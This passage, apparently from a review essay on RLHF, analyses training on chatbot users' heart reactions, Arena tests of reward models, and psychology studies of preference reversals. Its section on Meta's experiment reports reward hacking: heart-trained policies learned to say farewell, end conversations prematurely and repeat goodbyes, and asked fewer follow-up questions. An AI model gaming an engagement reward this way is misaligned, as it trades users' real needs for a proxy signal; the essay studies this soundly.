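Han and colleagues at Meta give a much more detailed account of training on user reactions. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since people who like a chatbot may both click more hearts and come back more often.

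Han and colleagues trained a reward model, a version of Llama 3 8B, to estimate the probability that a response will receive a heart. They used a million examples, labelled 1 if the user had clicked the heart and 0 otherwise, and raised the share of hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positive examples. On 5,000 later conversations, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen response with a heart scored higher than one without 85% of the time. But hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing. A model could achieve much of that 85% by recognising the kind of conversation, without being able to predict which of two responses to the same message a user would like better.

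Han and colleagues then tested whether the reward model predicts the effect of changing the chatbot. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, they compared the reward model's mean score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in the rate of hearts in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high given only ten versions. However, the reward model was trained and tested on hearts from the same product, so this is evidence that it predicts preferences within one feedback format.

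The main experiment compared three versions of Llama 3 70B, all trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, but with different weights on the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The predicted gains in the table are calculated from the reported mean scores.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
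|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change predicted by the reward model | | +18% | +33% |
| Mean helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are very rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. By the paper's confidence intervals, the true increase is about 19% to 37% at the higher weight and 1% to 19% at the lower one. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one user can send many prompts and click many hearts. After correcting for this, the result at the higher weight would probably still be statistically significant, but the one at the lower weight (p = 0.034) might not.

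The policy also learned to exploit the reward. Users often click the heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, although a farewell is often just a sign that a satisfied user is leaving. In one example, the version with a heart weight of 0.1 answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and ending the conversation. The version with a weight of 0.3 repeated its farewell turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

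But farewells explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. The share of responses containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each of those responses received twice the usual number of hearts, the total would rise by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues observed. The increase was largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so more hearts are not evidence of more accurate answers.

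The helpfulness score is the closest this experiment comes to a test across formats, because the helpfulness reward model was trained on annotators' comparisons. That score fell by 0.25 at the higher heart weight. The paper describes this as a 16% drop, but the percentage means little because the reward's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. The policy trained with the higher heart weight would therefore be slightly worse by annotators' standards, although the paper's introduction claims that training maintained helpfulness.

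The drop in the helpfulness score doesn't necessarily mean that users and annotators want different things. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, and they suggest the score fell because training divided a fixed budget among more goals. Replacing the heart reward with an unrelated one of equal weight would help separate the two explanations, but they did not report such a run.

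In an appendix, they tested whether a model trained on separate yes-or-no labels can rank responses to the same prompt. They took Anthropic's comparisons, kept one response from each pair and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they had not. On this dataset, a reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate on held-out comparisons than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. But the annotators had seen both responses, so the labels still came from comparisons.

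### Which offline measures predicted live votes

Live users can also provide the final test of a policy trained on other feedback. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used them to find out which offline measurements of a reward model predict how much people like the policy trained with it. The models are now old, but few experiments have collected human judgements of policies trained with so many different reward models.

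Frick and colleagues had each of nine released reward models score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response picked at random from the ranking as the rejected one. They trained a policy on each of the nine resulting datasets with direct preference optimisation. They then deployed the policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models.

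The table shows how well each reward model did on an earlier set of 16,038 Arena comparisons and how its policy did in the live votes. Accuracy is the share of earlier comparisons, excluding ties, in which the reward model picked the same winner as the user. The rank correlation shows how closely the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots in that set matched the users' ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena score of its policy |
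|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Each Arena score is uncertain by about 10 points. The unmodified starting model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement detectable in the votes. On the usual Elo scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time.

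Accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of the votes. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall, and the accuracies and Arena scores in the table give a correlation of 0.71. The rank correlation across chatbots barely predicted the votes. Skywork 27B had the highest rank correlation and the lowest accuracy, and its policy came near the bottom. A likely reason is that errors on individual pairs average out when a reward model ranks whole chatbots, whereas DPO trains on each pair separately. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same work, suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose one for evaluating chatbots.

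This is a reason to be cautious about the 0.95 correlation in the Meta study, which also came from averages over whole models. Such a correlation supports using the heart model to check a new version before release, but the live experiment is better evidence that the heart model works as a training reward.

Scores on the older benchmark RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. But with nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also tried many combinations of measure and prompt category, and the best of many correlations tends to look stronger than it is.

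They caution that they used one base model and one training method, and that reinforcement learning with newly generated responses might favour other measures. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects more generally that accuracy counts every error as equally harmful, although different errors affect the policy differently.

The Arena votes are comparisons, so they test whether a reward model's preferences extend to new people, prompts and policies, but not whether they extend to a different format. Biases specific to comparisons could also raise the correlation. A rule that favours the longer response agreed with 59.8% of the earlier votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieved. If Arena users prefer longer answers, a reward model with the same bias will be more accurate and its policy will win more votes. Frick and colleagues checked for this by adjusting the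 Arena scores for style. The correlations with accuracy on human comparisons fell only slightly, so style probably explains a small part of the result.

Nemotron 340B, which NVIDIA trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, is the closest the study comes to a test across formats. Its policy scored lowest, but three others were within 4 points of it, and the nine reward models also differ in size, base model and training data.

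### From user feedback to comparisons and back

A direct test would have annotators compare the same responses that users had reacted to. Three studies from 2026 include parts of this test, but none collects both user reactions and annotator comparisons for the same responses.

Peng and colleagues trained reward models on what users wrote after receiving a response. They used a language model to sort these messages by level of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit approval, and discarded those that remained neutral. Their 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 62.5% of the Arena comparisons collected by Frick and colleagues. The eight conventional reward models they tested, which had mostly learned from comparisons, agreed with 59.2% to 64.6%. Feedback on single responses therefore predicted these comparisons about as well as other comparisons did.

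That is encouraging for transfer, but the models had different base models and amounts of data, so none of the eight is a proper control. The range of scores is also narrow, since the rule favouring longer responses reaches 59.8% and the best combination of LLM judges in the earlier study reached 68.6%. Many of the positive labels are indirect, because the researchers counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction.

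In the opposite direction, Peng and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell responses that users liked from those they disliked, using 948 examples from different conversations. The models trained on comparisons did significantly worse than the one trained on user feedback. But this test pools responses to different prompts, and the models may have done worse only because training on comparisons doesn't determine how rewards for one prompt relate to rewards for another. A fair test would need reactions to several responses to the same prompt, which ordinary conversations rarely provide.

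Peng and colleagues also used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. This raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, where an LLM judge compares responses, from 55.7 to 63.5, while training with the conventional ArmoRM raised it to 57.7. User feedback thus improved results in comparisons, at least when a language model judged the responses.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a case where an LLM judge's preferences conflicted with users' feedback. They took 1,000 responses that users had criticised and had language models revise each one, once with the user's feedback and once without. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it. Yet the judge more often preferred the revision made without feedback. Even when only the feedback-informed revision had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time.

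The 34% figure overstates the conflict, because the judge could also declare a tie. It is also uncertain which revisions fixed the problem, because a language model decided this and its agreement with a human check was weak (a kappa of 0.24). The evidence is stronger for errors that the researchers planted, where the kappa was 0.81. There the judge chose the larger model's corrected response 54.6% of the time and the smaller model's 80.9%. The user feedback in this experiment identified an error that the judge often failed to notice, so the conflict may come from what the judge knew rather than what it preferred.

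In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied votes on 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When they asked language models to write answers that would attract more engagement, the models added explicit reasoning and evidence. But among real answers to the same question, those with more votes tended to be more emotional and expressive. A reward model trained to favor the kind of answer a language model writes to be popular might therefore predict real votes badly. The result may not apply to private reactions to a chatbot, because forum readers vote in public on answers written by people, and an answer that appears early or near the top can collect more votes than a better one.

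## Whether preferences survive a change of question

The tests so far assume that a rating or comparison measures a preference the person already has. Many psychologists doubt that such a preference always exists. They argue that people often work out an answer only when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question can produce a different answer. If they are right, ratings and comparisons could disagree no matter how careful the annotators are, and the single reward that the simulations assume is behind all formats would not exist.

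### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, one safe and one a long shot, and chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Someone with one stable value for each bet would have asked more for the bet they had chosen.

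In the second experiment, 66 students gave buying prices instead. In the third, 14 students played the bets for money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they made a final decision.

| | Selling prices, imaginary bets | Buying prices, imaginary bets | Selling prices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bet favoured both times | 54.4% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
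| Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |

Most mismatches go in one direction, but noise could produce the same pattern. In the first experiment, students priced the long shot higher 88.4% of the time. If they had chosen between bets by tossing a coin, they would have priced the long shot higher but chosen the other bet in 44.2% of cases, and done the reverse in 5.8%. The actual figures were close to these.

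The second experiment shows that the choices weren't random. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, and only 34% when it had the smaller one. The size of the loss had no such effect on prices. The size of the winnings affected prices but not choices. Random error would weaken both effects, but it wouldn't make losses matter only for choices and winnings only for prices.

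Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but that choosing between bets has no such starting point. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report the same reversals among casino customers in Las Vegas.

Another explanation is that people keep the same underlying values but combine them differently depending on the question. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that, under certain conditions, the same subjective values for probabilities and amounts could account for both attractiveness ratings and prices. People seemed to add the two values when rating a bet and multiply them when pricing it. Suppose the safe bet scores 9 for its probability and 2 for its amount, and the long shot scores 4 and 6. The safe bet then gets the higher rating (9 + 2 = 11 against 4 + 6 = 10), but the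 long shot gets the higher price (4 × 6 = 24 against 9 × 2 = 18). A reward model trained on such a person's ratings would predict their prices badly, even though their values are stable.

### Judging one option or two

Choosing and pricing differ in both the answer scale and the presentation, as ratings and comparisons did in the 2023 study. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, changed only the presentation. He asked 116 students to imagine looking for a second-hand music dictionary and to say how much they would pay. Some saw two dictionaries, and others saw only one of them.

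| Mean price | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Students who saw one | $24 | $20 |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered $8 more for the larger one, while those who saw only one offered $4 more for the smaller one, which was in better condition. The $4 gap could be chance (p = 0.1), but the $12 shift between the two presentations almost certainly is not (p < 0.001). Random errors in individual prices can't easily explain the shift, because they tend to average out across students.

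Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees one dictionary therefore relies mostly on its condition. A second dictionary provides a standard for the number of entries, which then affects the price more. The hypothesis also predicts that if preferences reverse, seeing both options will favor the one that is better on the hard-to-judge attribute.

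Hsee tested this prediction with two job candidates. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the computer language the job required. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70 programs. Students rated how well they could judge each attribute on a four-point scale, giving 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for the number of programs. As predicted, students offered the candidate with better grades a higher salary when each student saw only one candidate, but offered the more experienced candidate more when they saw both. A 1999 review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues describes many more such reversals.

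The hypothesis suggests that completeness should count for more when annotators see chatbot responses side by side, and that an obvious mistake or broken instruction should count for relatively more when they see a response alone. This fits the *Age of Empires* example, in which the fuller text won the comparison but received the lower rating. Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking annotators how well they can judge each attribute, as Hsee did.

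Either separate ratings or side-by-side comparisons can be the better guide to what people prefer. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged sets of dinnerware separately valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. That looks like a mistake, and people reversed it when they saw both sets. But a chatbot user normally reads one answer, so a separate rating may better predict how satisfied the user will be.

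### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifty crowd workers each chose the better response in 20 pairs. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked the worker to justify it. Four times per worker, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the worker's choice.

Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. Wu takes this failure to object, called choice blindness, as evidence that people construct the preferences used in RLHF while they answer.

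The workers' written explanations are more mixed evidence. In 21% of cases, workers praised something found only in the swapped response. In 34.5%, they described the response they had originally chosen, so they apparently remembered part of their reason for choosing it. Another 35.5% of explanations were too vague to attribute to either response. Nine workers who never objected had still noticed a swap, because they described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

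Workers missed 91% of the swaps, which shows that people are poor at checking what they chose. It doesn't show that they would choose differently if asked again, because they chose only once, before the swap. The 91% is also not an error rate for preference labels, since an ordinary annotation platform would have recorded the original choice.

In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's comparison data before training reward models, to measure the effect of wrong labels. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were wrong for a model with 2 billion. Accuracy on held-out pairs changed much less, and was only 4.5 points lower for the smaller model with 30% of labels reversed.

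The Bradley-Terry model predicts that random label errors can shrink the reward gap between two responses without changing which one has the higher reward. Suppose people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, and a researcher reverses 20% of the labels at random. The preferred response then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels, and the reward gap that fits the data falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

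Errors were more harmful when they were concentrated on close pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of held-out pairs, compared with the model trained on the original labels. Reversing a random 30% changed its preference on only 20%. A feedback format that consistently reversed close pairs could therefore do serious harm. Ordinary noise would do less harm, because annotators who guess still get about half of the close pairs right.

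### Which answers contain a preference

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check whether annotations express preferences before deciding how to combine them. It places answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which contain no information about what a person values, to genuine preferences. The table's examples come from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings. In each, one person gave the same response very different scores.

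| Type of answer | What produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot, based on what comes to mind | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person is confused or inattentive | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
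| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled | A response agreeing that a good person can't lead an insurrection: 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. Someone might really prefer a warm greeting but use the scale carelessly.

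Rewording a prompt is a better test. In PluriHarms, another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

Two of these pairs show the difference between a systematic effect of wording and instability in individual answers. Two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls had mean ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so people on average found one wording more harmful. Two requests about finding weaknesses in software had almost equal means, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Individual answers were about as unstable for this pair as for the reactor pair.

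In the paper's most striking result, filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But people did not rate the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly, by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. This measure can penalise careful annotators. Someone who rates four self-harm prompts 10, 40, 70 and 100 because they differ in severity may count as more inconsistent than someone who rates them all about 95.

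Annotators in the more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering therefore left a stricter group, which would change some majority judgements even if everyone's preferences were genuine.

The 18.6% may also combine the effects of two different filters. In simulated panels of five, the majority judgement changed for 17 prompts when all five annotators came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Adding these gives 28, which is 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If the figure comes from this sum, removing the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of the judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

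### Comparing answers to different instructions

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared responses to two different instructions and decided which response better answered its own instruction. In one example, a response about a scratching dog suggested a bath for dry skin, and a response to a request for chili recipes said it couldn't help. Each had already lost to another response to its own instruction. When an annotator compared the two, the dog response won because it at least answered the question.

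When two responses to the same instruction had both won, or both lost, an earlier comparison with another response, annotators picked a winner between them in 71% of cases. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators did not favour the earlier winner in 48% of cases, favouring the earlier loser in 19% and calling a tie in 28% (figures are rounded).

The researchers conclude that preferences depend on the context of the comparison, but a person with one stable preference could make the same choices. Suppose someone would rate two answers to one question 7 and 6, and two answers to another question 3 and 2. Within each question, the 7 beats the 6 and the 3 beats the 2. If the person then prefers the 6 to the 3, an answer that lost its first comparison has beaten one that won, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. The new comparison adds information about how the ratings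 differ between questions, which comparisons within a single question leave out.

That information seems useful for training. On a summarisation task, a policy trained on a mixture of both kinds of comparison had a win rate against reference summaries 4.2 points higher than one trained on an equal number of same-instruction comparisons. ChatGPT supplied the training labels and judged the results, so this doesn't show that people would see the same improvement. People agreed less often about summaries of different posts (62%) than about summaries of the same post (69%).

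### How much noise can explain

People can have stable preferences and still give inconsistent answers, especially when two responses are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, as we would expect if they have real preferences and make random errors. However, the 15-point gap is uncertain by about 22 points either way, so this sample alone can't establish that people repeat strong preferences more often.

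The overall repeat rate of 68.0% (51 of 75) also understates how stable the preferences were, because it treats a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a reversal. Across the whole study, 18% of judgements were ties. At that rate, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes would have been moves to a tie, and only 10 or 11 would have been reversals. Participants would then have reversed about 17% of the pairs on which they named a winner both times, half the 34% flip rate between ratings and comparisons in the 2023 study. The pairs and annotators differ too much for a direct comparison, but noise may explain less of that 34% than the raw repeat rate suggests.

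Noise should mostly affect weak preferences, but a change of question can reverse strong ones. In the first betting experiment, students rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later priced the long shot higher and 3.06 if they did not, so they were no less sure of the choices they later contradicted. In the 2023 study, by contrast, the pairs that flipped had smaller rating gaps, as we would expect from noise.

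Stable differences between people are a third possible cause of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. It attributed more of the disagreements it sampled to differences in taste, such as preferred length, than to errors in the responses. Such differences can make the formats seem to conflict when different people answer in each, as in the 2023 study.

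### Separating noise from an effect of format

Separating noise from an effect of format would require the same people to judge the same pairs at least twice in each format. Let *p* be the probability that a person picks the first response in one format, and *q* the probability in the other. If we ignore ties and assume independent answers, the repeat rates are *p*² + (1 − *p*)² and *q*² + (1 − *q*)², as in the noise ceiling calculation. The agreement rate between formats is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

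The average of the two repeat rates, minus the rate at which the formats agree with each other, equals (*p* − *q*)². If each format agrees with itself 70% of the time and the two agree with each other 70% of the time, format has no effect, however noisy the answers are. If they agree with each other only 55% of the time, (*p* − *q*)² averages 0.15, so *p* and *q* typically differ by about 0.39.

Agreement between two formats can fall below the average of their repeat rates even when people don't reverse their preferences. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, both formats favour the same response and one is noisier, yet agreement is 9 points below that average. To identify reversals, researchers would need many judgements of each pair, from one person or from a large group as in Hsee's study. They could also vary one attribute at a time, such as completeness or tone, and test whether its influence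 changes with the format. Noise alone would weaken the influence of every attribute, while a systematic effect would make some matter more and others less.

The design should cover all four combinations of answer scale and presentation, so that researchers can tell which one causes an effect. The time between judgements should be the same whether or not the format changes, because people's views can also change over time.

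Such a test would be affordable. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. At the same price, having the same people repeat 500 comparisons once and rate each response separately twice would take 2,500 extra judgements and cost $1,250. With 500 pairs, the gap between the average repeat rate and the cross-format rate would have a standard error of at most about 2.5 percentage points. Having them also rate the responses side by side, to separate the effect of the rating scale from that of presentation, would cost up to $1,000 more.
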